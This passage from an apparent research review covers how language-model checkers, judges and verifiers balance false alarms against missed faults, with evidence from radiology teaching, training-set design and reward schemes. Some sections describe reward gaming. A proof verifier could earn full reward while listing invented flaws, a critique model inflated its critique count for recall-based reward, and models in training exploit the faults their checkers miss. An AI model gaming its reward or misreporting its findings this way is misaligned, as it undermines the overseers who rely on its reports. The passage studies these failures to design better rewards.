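Rejection of flawed problems rose to nearly 100%, though three of the four models solved fewer sound problems. Part of the improvement must be in reporting, because a model that notices a flaw now has a field to report it in. But when Opus 4.8 had failed to reject a flawed problem, it usually hadn't mentioned the flaw at all, so the new field probably made it check more as well.

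Opus 5's starting figure of 12 is also a reason to be cautious about small tests. In three earlier runs with the original status field, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems. About a day later, with the same prompt and the same reported model version, it rejected 12. The researchers can't tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's results vary that much between runs.

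*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, rules out poor arithmetic as the main cause. The researchers set the loads on beams and the speeds of spinning disks at known percentages above or below the point of failure. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 overloaded beams, and accepted some that were 10% to 30% past collapse. When asked separately for the collapse load, the models were typically within about 0.014% of the correct value.

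The researchers then took a new set of designs and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it was given, and neither rejected a sound one. Opus 5 had accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs when asked for a full set of answers. The narrow question also helped GPT-6 Luna, which had the opposite fault. It rejected at least half of the sound disks when asked for full answers, but none of them when asked only about feasibility.

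This is a good reason to ask whether a problem is sound before asking for its solution, although Yang and Wang recommend testing that arrangement before relying on it. The beam problems were also a little awkward to label because three of the four requested quantities still had valid answers after collapse, so "solved" was partly true. Giving each quantity its own status raised the rejection rate on the original beams, but not consistently on the new designs.

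The experiments also varied the scoring. One prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, took away 9 for a wrong one and gave 0 for "cannot solve". If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 90%. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms, but Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 sound beams.

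### Judges that accept wrong answers

Many of these tests use a model to mark the replies, and that model can also settle too soon. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Among the three best judges, about 60% to 65% of the errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

That understates the leniency if most of the answers were right, as they probably were. Suppose 80% were right and the judge was correct 89.5% of the time, which is about the best judge's accuracy. It would have accepted roughly a third of the wrong answers and rejected only about 5% of the right ones.

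One reason to doubt this result is that the best judges all scored only about 88% on a set of easy school science questions, even though they had the correct answer in front of them. An automatic marker supplied the true labels. If it sometimes failed to recognise a right answer, a judge that correctly accepted that answer would look too lenient. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the marker may be wrong in a small fraction of cases.

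Models have been too lenient in other tasks as well. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which models that checked citations accepted claims the cited passage didn't support. Shen and colleagues tried code reviewers that had no reference answer, and these also accepted many wrong patches. But not every model is lenient, since Mistral Large 3 rejected most of the correct calculations in Nusrat's test.

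Anyone using a model as a judge has to measure both of its error rates on cases with known answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how the two combine. If θ is the true share of right answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a right one and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one, the judge will on average accept a share of θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, a model that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of the worst models most. Rearranging the formula recovers the true share, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new cases as on the known ones.

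The Stanford results on patient questions also depend on a judge. The main figures use marks from GPT-5.4, which itself had the lowest rate of premature closure among the five models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the same replies and agreed with GPT-5.4 fairly well (0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is somewhat reassuring, but Opus 4.7 was another of the models tested, and two models can miss the same problems.

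### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured how often a model reports that nothing is wrong before it has grounds to. FixedBench came close with its partly fixed bugs, but an agent that leaves bad code unchanged may not have reached any conclusion about it.

A direct test could use three versions of each case. Mandell's example of the woman with a history of migraine would work well, because a headache that peaks within a minute is a warning sign of a bleed. In the test, she asks whether she can just take her usual tablets.

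| What the model learns at the start | Right first response |
|---|---|
| The headache built up slowly, like all her others, and she has no other symptoms | Reassure her, and say what should make her seek help |
| The headache reached its worst within a minute | Send her for emergency care |
| Nothing about how the headache began | Ask how it began |

In the third version, the model should be able to get the missing fact by asking, just as a code reviewer can open another file. Reassuring her without asking would count as a premature all-clear, even if the headache turned out to be an ordinary migraine. Otherwise a model could do well by luck, because most headaches in people with migraine are migraines.

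Doctors should first confirm that the third version can't be decided from the information it gives. It should contain no alarming words, since the Stanford results suggest that models are more careful when they see them. The first version tests for the opposite fault, which is to keep asking questions after the model has everything it needs. A model that does this should lose marks, or the test will reward hesitation.

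The reply needs separate labels for "sound", "faulty" and "not enough information", because Yang and Wang's models sometimes found a flaw and then reported "solved". The scoring should also consider the model's reason, because a model that asks the woman about her diet still doesn't know how the headache began.

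## Choosing training cases in which nothing is wrong

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding models make needless edits because nearly all of their training tasks required an edit. The obvious remedy is to add clean cases, meaning cases without the kind of fault the model is checking for. Medical teachers have a similar problem, because most practice X-rays are abnormal, while most that front-line doctors see are normal. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, one radiologist says that academic training doesn't normally cover "the reading of normal cases", although someone screening for breast cancer may read 100 cases without finding a cancer.

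### What more normal X-rays did to students

van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, tested the effect of the mix on 103 third-year medical students who had never had formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 images and found out after each one whether it was normal and, if not, what the diagnosis was. For some students 30% of the practice images were normal, and for the others 70%. They also watched a 23-minute lecture, either before or after practising. Everyone then took a test with 12 normal and 8 abnormal images, without knowing the proportions.

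| Normal images in practice | Order of teaching | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practice, then lecture | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| 70% | Practice, then lecture | 89.1% | 65.2% |
| 30% | Lecture, then practice | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| 70% | Lecture, then practice | 89.6% | 72.8% |

Practising on mostly normal images led each student to raise about 1.6 fewer false alarms on the test but miss about 0.6 more abnormalities. The researchers call this a "criterion shift", meaning that the students changed how much evidence they needed before calling an image abnormal.

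The averages don't suggest that the students also became better at telling normal from abnormal. A common measure of that skill is d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ was about 2.0 for the students who practised on mostly abnormal images and 1.8 for the others. These figures are rough because some of the sensitivities are close to 100%. The students' ability to name the right disease didn't depend on the mix of normal and abnormal images either.

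Teaching order had a more useful effect. Specificity was about 6 percentage points higher among students who saw the lecture first, with no loss of sensitivity, even though only 2 of the lecture's 18 example images were normal. The evidence is weaker (p = 0.03), and the students took the test straight after training, so the benefit may not have lasted. Still, the result suggests that knowing what to look for can reduce false alarms without causing more misses.

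Pusic and colleagues had already found the same trade-off in 2012, among doctors training in emergency medicine. According to the summary in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), doctors who practised on more normal images missed more fractures, and the best mix was 50% to 70% abnormal. Adding clean cases to reduce false alarms will probably also lead to more missed faults.

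Later teaching has drawn on that range, though not always accurately. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* cites it to support a set in which about 25% of the images are normal and 75% are abnormal.

### Normal images that look abnormal

Boutis and colleagues wanted to know whether normal images are easy to interpret, as the usual teaching collections imply. They gathered 234 ankle X-rays of children whose doctors wanted to rule out a fracture, and about 62% were normal. Medical students and doctors gave 16,535 ratings and received feedback after each case.

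On average, participants were right about 76% of the normal images and 52% of the abnormal ones, though the abnormal images were scored a little more strictly because a correct answer also required marking the right place. But the difficulty scores for the two groups overlapped widely, and some normal images were among the hardest. Participants were no more confident on normal images than on abnormal ones.

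Normal images were harder when the child was younger, when the ankle was tender over the outer bone, and when the X-ray showed a secondary ossification centre, a separate island of growing bone that can look like a broken fragment. The chest X-ray test also had some normal images that were easy to misread, and only 18% of the students recognised the hardest one as normal.

Boutis and colleagues suggest giving beginners a high proportion of normal images, then giving more experienced readers mostly abnormal images with a few difficult normal ones.

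### How much of this applies to models

These results apply to AI only by analogy. The students saw 20 practice images, but a developer can train a model on many thousands of cases, which may be enough to improve its skill as well as move its threshold. Few published experiments have varied the share of clean cases in a model's training and measured both false alarms and misses, so there is no recommended mix for models.

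*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different habit, self-correction. Researchers interfered with a model's internal activity to push it off topic, then studied whether it would correct itself. They trained a small model on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the examples showed a self-correction. With a larger share of these examples, the model tried to correct itself more often, but the proportion of attempts that improved the answer stayed flat.

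Examples in a prompt can also change how readily a model acts. In *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (2026), a model corrected computer-generated transcripts of speech after seeing a few examples of transcription errors. With five examples instead of three, the model made many more edits, and a larger proportion of them made the transcript worse. The prompt may have taught the model that transcripts usually need correcting.

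### Choosing the share of clean cases

Matching the training mix to the real prevalence of faults can waste a lot of training. If 1 item in 100 is faulty, a set of 10,000 realistic cases contains only 100 faults, which may be too few to cover all the ways things go wrong. Most developers will want a higher proportion of faulty cases.

Training on a larger share of faulty cases than occurs in real use makes the model predict too many faults, but this can be corrected if the model gives a probability p that a case is faulty. If t is the share of faulty cases in training and r is the real share, the corrected odds of a fault are the model's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by [r/(1 − r)] ÷ [t/(1 − t)].

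Suppose half of the training cases were faulty and the model gives an item an 80% chance of being faulty, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of real items are faulty, those odds should be multiplied by 1/19, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. This correction works only if the model's probabilities were accurate on the training mix and if real faulty and sound items resemble those in training. It also can't be applied to a model that just writes "I found a bug" without giving a probability.

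A reasonable plan is to start with about half clean cases, then train copies of the model on different mixes, for example 30%, 50% and 70% clean cases, and test them all on the same material. If one copy has fewer false alarms than the others without missing more problems, its mix is better. If fewer false alarms always come with more misses, the mix is only moving the threshold for reporting a problem, and the developer should choose according to how much harm each kind of error does. In that case it may be easier to leave the training data alone and adjust the threshold after training.

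### Finding hard clean cases

Adding thousands of obviously sound cases probably won't teach a model much about the cases that cause false alarms. The model needs examples of sound work that looks faulty.

Existing bug-finding tools produce plenty of false alarms, which would make good training cases because something in each one misled a tool. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of warnings from such tools at the technology company Tencent. People reviewed each warning in two independent rounds, and the collection contains 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs. But a reviewer who rejects a warning about one line hasn't shown that the rest of the code is sound, so the training label should be "this warning is wrong" rather than "this code has no bugs".

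Careful work can look suspicious because it contains safeguards. For *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 matched pairs of backtests, which estimate how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. One version in each pair had a planted flaw, such as letting the strategy use information from the future, and the clean version had the precautions a careful analyst would take.

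When given an open-ended request to find flaws, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 45 of the 48 clean programs and only 35 of the 48 flawed ones. Across the models in the study, most false alarms flagged a legitimate safeguard as a flaw. One reported unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set a realistic cost.

This test involved no training, but it shows what to put in a training set. It also shows that a developer should try a better prompt before training a model. When the prompt listed the possible flaws, DeepSeek flagged all 48 flawed programs and 10 clean ones. Adding that clean cases were common reduced the false alarms to zero, and the model still caught every flaw. The same addition was far less effective with the older GPT-4o mini, which flagged 38 of the clean programs.

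Experts can also write hard clean cases. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to trick models into misjudging grammar. A sentence qualified if at least two of five models misjudged it. In most languages, correct sentences that models would reject were harder to come up with than incorrect ones that models would accept.

Burkert and colleagues kept the strongest models off the panel of five so that the sentences wouldn't merely reflect those models' peculiar weaknesses. For training, a developer would want some cases that do reflect the weaknesses of the model being trained, because its false alarms show where it needs practice. Using several other models to choose the remaining cases should keep the set from becoming too narrow.

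A training set shouldn't have so many hard cases that it has too few ordinary ones. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, people without medical training learned to spot broken hips in X-rays with immediate feedback. They learned less when the training set contained disproportionately many difficult images. Perhaps they needed to see typical examples before they could understand the exceptions. It is unclear whether models need this too, but it would be easy to test.

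### Making matched pairs

A hard clean case is most useful beside a faulty case that looks nearly the same. Students seem to benefit from such comparisons. The systematic review *What works in radiology education for medical students* describes an online course after which students were worse at recognising normal images than abnormal ones. It also cites work by Kok and colleagues in which showing normal and diseased images side by side reduced this problem.

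One way to make a pair is to repair a real fault, as FixedBench does by applying each project's accepted fix. The faulty version then contains a mistake somebody actually made. But the repair may be incomplete, or may come with unrelated changes, as Goel and colleagues found in patches by both agents and people. Repaired code also tends to have extra code, such as a check, so a model might learn that code with more checks is sound.

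The other way is to plant a fault in sound work. The developer can then control the type, size and location of the fault, and make as many pairs as the budget allows. But planted faults are often too obvious, like most of the errors in Nusrat's medical physics test. A set that combines repaired and planted faults should be harder to solve with a single superficial rule.

Grammar correction has a particularly cheap method. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) recounts that developers commonly removed sentences needing no correction from their training data, because older models missed too many errors. Language models have less trouble finding errors, so the paper proposes adding such sentences. It turns each corrected sentence into a second example, in which the right response is to leave it alone:

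- "Alice have a cat." becomes "Alice has a cat."
- "Alice has a cat." stays "Alice has a cat."

*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) trains a grammar corrector partly on clean examples that should be left unchanged. It also uses other measures, such as a later penalty for excessive edits.

A model trained on only two versions of each piece of work could learn that edited work is sound. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) trained a small checker to judge whether another model's complaint about a piece of code was valid. To keep the checker from learning this shortcut, it used four versions of the code for each complaint about a real defect.

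| Version of the code | What should happen to the complaint's score |
|---|---|
| The original, with the defect | Starting point |
| The defect repaired | Falls |
| Something unrelated changed | Stays the same |
| Names changed or lines moved, with no effect on what the code does | Stays the same |

A checker trained only to label complaints as valid or invalid scored the defective version higher than the repaired one in 50% of pairs, no better than chance. With the full training, the figure was between 77% and 89% on the same benchmark, depending on the evaluation. But the paper also reports one comparison in which a simple classifier reached 85% and the full method 88%, so the extra versions may have contributed less than the first result suggests.

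Song and colleagues measured both false alarms and misses on a separate set of real code reviews. Compared with the original reviewer, their checker reduced false alarms from 2.14 to 1.65 per proposed change, while the share of valid complaints kept hardly changed (58% before and 57% after). This is some evidence that training on contrasting versions can reduce false alarms without causing many more misses. The checker was still only modestly good at separating valid from invalid complaints, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment also didn't vary the share of clean cases.

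### When a clean case has a hidden fault

If a supposedly clean case contains a fault, training on it teaches the model to overlook that fault. The damage can grow quickly as a developer adds more supposedly clean cases.

Suppose 10% of the cases labelled clean contain an unnoticed fault, and every case labelled faulty is labelled correctly. In a set of 10,000 cases with half labelled clean, 500 of the 5,500 faulty cases have the wrong label, or 9%. If 90% are labelled clean, 900 of the 1,900 faulty cases have the wrong label, or 47%. The model is then trained to pass almost as many faulty cases as it is trained to report. Unnoticed faults are also likely to be subtle, so the wrong labels probably fall mostly on the kinds of fault that people most need help with.

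An error rate of 10% is realistic. When Farrag ran stronger tests on the 164 supposedly correct programs in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming tasks, 17 failed. Another set had 533 pairs but only 91 distinct, supposedly correct programs. Eight of those failed stronger tests, and they appeared 46 times in total. A developer who trains on such a set without removing duplicates will train the model on the same mislabeled programs repeatedly.

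Hard clean cases need the most checking. Farrag examined all 135 programs that had passed an initial audit but that at least one model had rejected when asked to explain and fix any fault. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 were ambiguous, and Farrag found no defect in 23. The remaining six kept their earlier classification. A developer who added these apparent false alarms to the training set as clean cases would have trained the model to ignore real faults, many of which a reviewer had correctly identified.

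People miss faults in training data too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues in which a model trained to criticise code found errors in training data rated "flawless". The model also invented bugs, so someone had to check the bugs it reported.

Real material with planted faults can also contain faults that nobody planted. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests agents on apps with planted defects. For each agent, the researchers took 20 reports that matched no planted defect and checked them by replaying the agent's actions and reading the source code. Without such a check, a report of a real but unplanted defect would count as a false alarm.

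Clean training cases need the same checks as the clean cases in an evaluation. Developers should run the strongest available tests and have several different models look for faults. They should also record the checks behind each clean label, so that they can find and remove the weakest labels later.

Independent reviewers help when there is no test to run. In the M-GATE project, linguists earned money only for sentences that tricked enough models, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence without knowing which models it had tricked, and either could reject it. They removed about one in six.

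*Blending electronic techniques with traditional teaching methods to enhance chest X-ray interpretation* used a teaching image only if three specialists agreed on whether it was normal. Requiring unanimous agreement makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline images, which doctors will still see at work. A developer could settle some of these cases with better evidence, such as a later scan, instead of discarding them.

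### Marks that give the answer away

A model may learn to recognise signs of how the cases were made instead of the fault itself. In one set that Farrag audited, 277 of the 528 distinct buggy programs didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, while all the correct programs did. A model trained on this set could identify about half of the buggy programs, without false alarms, by looking only at the layout. It would then do badly on neatly formatted code with a real bug.

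Some of those labels were also wrong for the reviewers' task. The reviewers were instructed to ignore indentation, but 28 of the programs labelled buggy differed from a correct one only in indentation.

Sentence length can also give the answer away. Burkert and colleagues chose correct and incorrect sentences with similar lengths overall, with medians of 39 and 35 characters. Even so, in four languages a rule based only on length would have matched the label 72% to 90% of the time. They found no sign that models were using length, but the models hadn't trained on these sentences. Training on them would strongly reward a model for using length.

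A developer can look for these clues by training a simple program on length, formatting, date and source alone. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, the set needs revision. Both versions in a pair should also go through the same processing. For example, if an AI rewrites sound code to plant a fault, it should also rewrite the clean version without changing what the code does. Otherwise the model can learn to spot the AI's style.

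The final check should use natural faults and sound work from a source not used in training. A model that does well on planted faults but poorly on natural ones may have learned to recognize signs that a fault was planted, although the natural faults may also be harder to find.

### Adding cases that nobody can decide

Some training cases should have "cannot tell" as the right answer, but only if the model will meet such cases in use. *Evaluation of a short training course of chest X-ray interpretation*, a study of training in childhood tuberculosis, tested health workers on 20 images and let them answer "unreadable", "normal" or "suggestive of TB". Two of the images were unreadable, and health workers with only the last two options would have had to guess on them.

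As in the migraine example, a developer can make an undecidable case by taking a case with a known answer and removing the decisive fact. The complete version should stay in the training set, so that the model learns to hesitate because the fact is missing and not because of the subject. "Cannot tell" is the right final answer only when the model has no way of finding out.

Expert disagreement isn't enough to put a case in this group. Experts may disagree because the case is difficult, and a model trained on those cases could learn to give up on hard ones. Farrag's ambiguous programs are better candidates because the written requirement didn't specify what the program should do.

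Too many undecidable cases might also make a model abstain when it has enough information, much as extra normal X-rays made students miss abnormalities. A developer should therefore start with a small share of undecidable cases and count how often the model abstains on the complete versions.

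## Setting the reward so that a correct null finding pays

Even well-chosen training cases can teach a model to raise false alarms if the reward is wrong. Suppose a developer gives one point for each right verdict, and 10% of the cases are clean. A model that always reports a fault, without reading anything, scores 90%. A model that checks each case, and correctly judges 90% of the faulty cases and 90% of the clean ones, also scores 90%, so the reward does not favor checking.

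The developer can fix this by giving the clean cases as much total weight as the faulty ones, either by using equal numbers of each or by awarding nine points for a right verdict on a clean case. A model that always reports a fault then gets half of the available points, while one that really checks still gets 90%.

It is best to reward correct null findings from the start of training. In many current methods, the model answers each case several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that scored above the average for that case. Once a model reports a fault every time, all its answers to a clean case earn the same reward. None is above average, so the model stops learning from clean cases.

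Rewarding a model for finding as much as possible causes similar trouble. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, whose reward at first depended on recall, the share of human reviewers' criticisms that it also made. The model learned to produce far too many critiques, which raised its reward but made it worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched criticisms, but after long training the model began repeating the same critique. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a code reviewer whose reward comes from a checklist. Longer reviews are likely to satisfy more items, so the reward includes a penalty for length.

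### When a finding is worth reporting

A better reward starts from what a finding is worth to the person who reads it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this from OpenAI's work on automated code review. Let p be the chance that a finding is right, S the cost it saves if it is right, V the cost of having a person check it, and F the harm done by a false alarm. The expected value of reporting it is

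pS − V − (1 − p)F

This is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Without V, the threshold would have the same form as the one for treating a patient, H/(B + H). V is included because somebody has to check the finding whether or not it is right.

Suppose a bug would do 100 units of harm if it reached users, a check takes effort equivalent to 5 units, and a false alarm does 15 units of harm. The threshold for reporting is 20/115, or about 17%, so the reviewer should report even a fairly doubtful suspicion. If fixing the problem prevents only 6 units of harm, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If fixing it prevents less than the 5 units of effort the check takes, the reviewer should stay silent even when certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

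These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But they show that a false alarm isn't always a mistake in judgement, because a finding just above the 17% threshold is worth reporting even though such findings are wrong about five times in six.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding system. Telling the reviewer to report as many findings as possible raises recall, the share of real problems it finds, but lowers precision, the share of its findings that are right. Asking only for the most serious and certain problems does the reverse. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time.

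Human evaluators found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code, instead of seeing only the changed lines. As with doctors, better evidence improved both measures, which changing the threshold could not do.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes Codex writes by itself, so the other 64% get a clean review. Authors change their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, since an author can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz recalls being sure a comment was wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that it was right.

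The figures also don't show how many of the clean reviews were correct. OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after changes go in, but gives no number. It warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz says people have already begun to do so. This is more dangerous when the reviewer is tuned for precision, because it may detect a possible problem but not report it if its confidence is below the threshold.

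OpenAI doesn't use this reviewer to reward the models that write code. During training, it prefers checkers that catch as many mistakes as possible, even though they will be over-sensitive. Those checkers can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted. OpenAI thinks a single model might do both jobs badly.

A training checker can make many mistakes and still be useful. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), if a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the learning signal shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* of its full strength. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 25%, the signal keeps 70% of its strength and still favours right answers.

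That result assumes the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. If a checker always objects to one legitimate style, the model will learn to avoid that style. The formula also treats false alarms and missed faults alike, so it can't explain why OpenAI prefers over-sensitive checkers. OpenAI probably prefers them because a model in training will learn to exploit any kind of fault that its checker reliably misses.

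### How DeepSeek's verifier could invent flaws

For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, called a verifier, to judge whether mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are correct. Nobody can run tests on such proofs, and they often have no final answer to check. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws.

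The verifier had to list any flaws in a proof and then score it. If the reply was in the right format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's. The reward was therefore 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a score that was off by 0.5, and 0 for confusing a sound proof with a fatally flawed one.

On a sound proof, this reward discourages false alarms, because a verifier that claims a flaw and lowers the proof's score loses points. But on a flawed proof, the verifier can give the right score, list flaws that don't exist, and still earn full marks, because the reward doesn't depend on the list.

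To close this loophole, mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses for accuracy and justification, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier therefore got no reward for a right score supported only by invented flaws. The table shows the effect, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

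| Proof | Verifier's report | Original reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Score 0, real flaws | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Score 0, invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Score 1, no flaws | 0 | 0 |
| Minor errors | Score 0.5, invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
| Minor errors | Score 1, no flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound | Score 0.5, invented flaws | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sound | Score 1, no flaws | 1 | 1 |

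With the combined reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to score well on it. New ratings from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

Oddly, the meta-verifier is told to accept any analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so only the original score reward penalizes a verifier for wrongly reporting no flaws. A verifier that can't find the error in a slightly flawed proof earns 0.5 if it reports no flaws and 0 if it invents one. This is a good defence against false alarms, but it also makes "no flaws" a fairly safe guess.

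Shao and colleagues found the same leniency when a model had to write a proof and assess it in one reply. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model calls it correct, and up to 0.24 if the model identifies what is wrong. A correct proof earns 0.76. The model gets the remaining 0.24 only if it also makes the correct null finding that its proof has no flaws.

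### Labelling a proof as correct when searches find nothing

As the proofs became harder, labelling them by hand took too long, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reported a flaw, the meta-verifier checked the claim several times, and the claim was accepted if most of the checks confirmed it.

DeepSeek gave a proof the lowest score from its analyses if enough of the analyses with that score had confirmed flaws. If no analysis produced a confirmed flaw, DeepSeek labelled the proof "correct". It discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek says that checks found the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

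Here, the label "correct" means that repeated searches found no flaw. If each search independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 searches all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier lacks the knowledge needed to recognize the flaw, it may miss it every time. Repeated answers from one model are also far from independent, as Mahmud found with circuit reviews.

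DeepSeek ran 64 analyses per proof when it attempted the hardest contest problems. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The problems they judged fully solved, including 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition, had proofs that passed all 64 analyses. This is encouraging, but it covers at most a few dozen problems, all of a kind the model had practised.

Rewarding correct null findings may work less well for software. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that people repeatedly searched the same 50 proposed code changes for problems, and each new search found real ones that the previous search had missed, with no sign that they were close to finding them all. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a training method that relies much more on failed checks than on passed ones.

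### What later verifiers gained from each change

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, also trained a proof verifier, this time for university-level proofs. They added changes one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs it had not trained on.

| Version of the verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
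| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Also trained on more hard proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Also trained on repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Also accepts a proof only if eight checks all pass it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the verifier stricter. Its d′, the measure of skill we can also calculate from van Geel's X-ray results, rose only from about 0.75 to 0.85. Rewarding the reasons as well raised d′ to 1.0. The extra flawed proofs then left d′ at 1.0, so they only moved the threshold, much as practising on mostly abnormal X-rays did for the students.

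The largest gain came from about 1,200 repaired proofs, which raised d′ to 1.6. A model revised flawed proofs using experts' corrections, and strong models checked the results. The repaired proofs restored the balance between sound and flawed cases. They were also hard clean cases, since each closely resembled a flawed proof. The experiment can't separate these two effects. With only 94 test proofs, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

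Requiring a proof to pass all eight checks made the verifier stricter again, since a single objection was now enough to reject it. The verifier rejected many more flawed proofs and accepted only slightly fewer sound ones. This suggests that some checks caught flaws that others missed, while the checks wrongly objected to mostly the same sound proofs.

Verifiers can also be right for the wrong reasons. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, the share of flawed proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12 percentage points when Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it had treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error.

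### Rewarding "I don't know"

Sometimes a verifier can't decide, and most scoring systems punish it for admitting this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess is always at least as likely to score as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined worked this way.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. For t = 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, the same penalty that Yang and Wang put in a prompt for impossible engineering problems.

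Kalai and colleagues proposed this mainly for tests, and using it as a training reward is harder. Several researchers have tried the simplest version, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this fixes the threshold at 50% for every question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other rewards on general-knowledge questions, using a small model from Meta.

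| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Abstention pays only if no sampled answer is right | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

With the reward of 1, 0 or −1, the model gave far fewer wrong answers but also many fewer right ones. The model gives a group of answers to each question, and Gao and colleagues explain that early in training many groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". The algorithm then makes "I don't know" more likely, and the model may stop answering before it has learned what it could get right. Gao and colleagues' own scheme, in the last row, rewards abstention if no answer in the group is right and penalises it otherwise.

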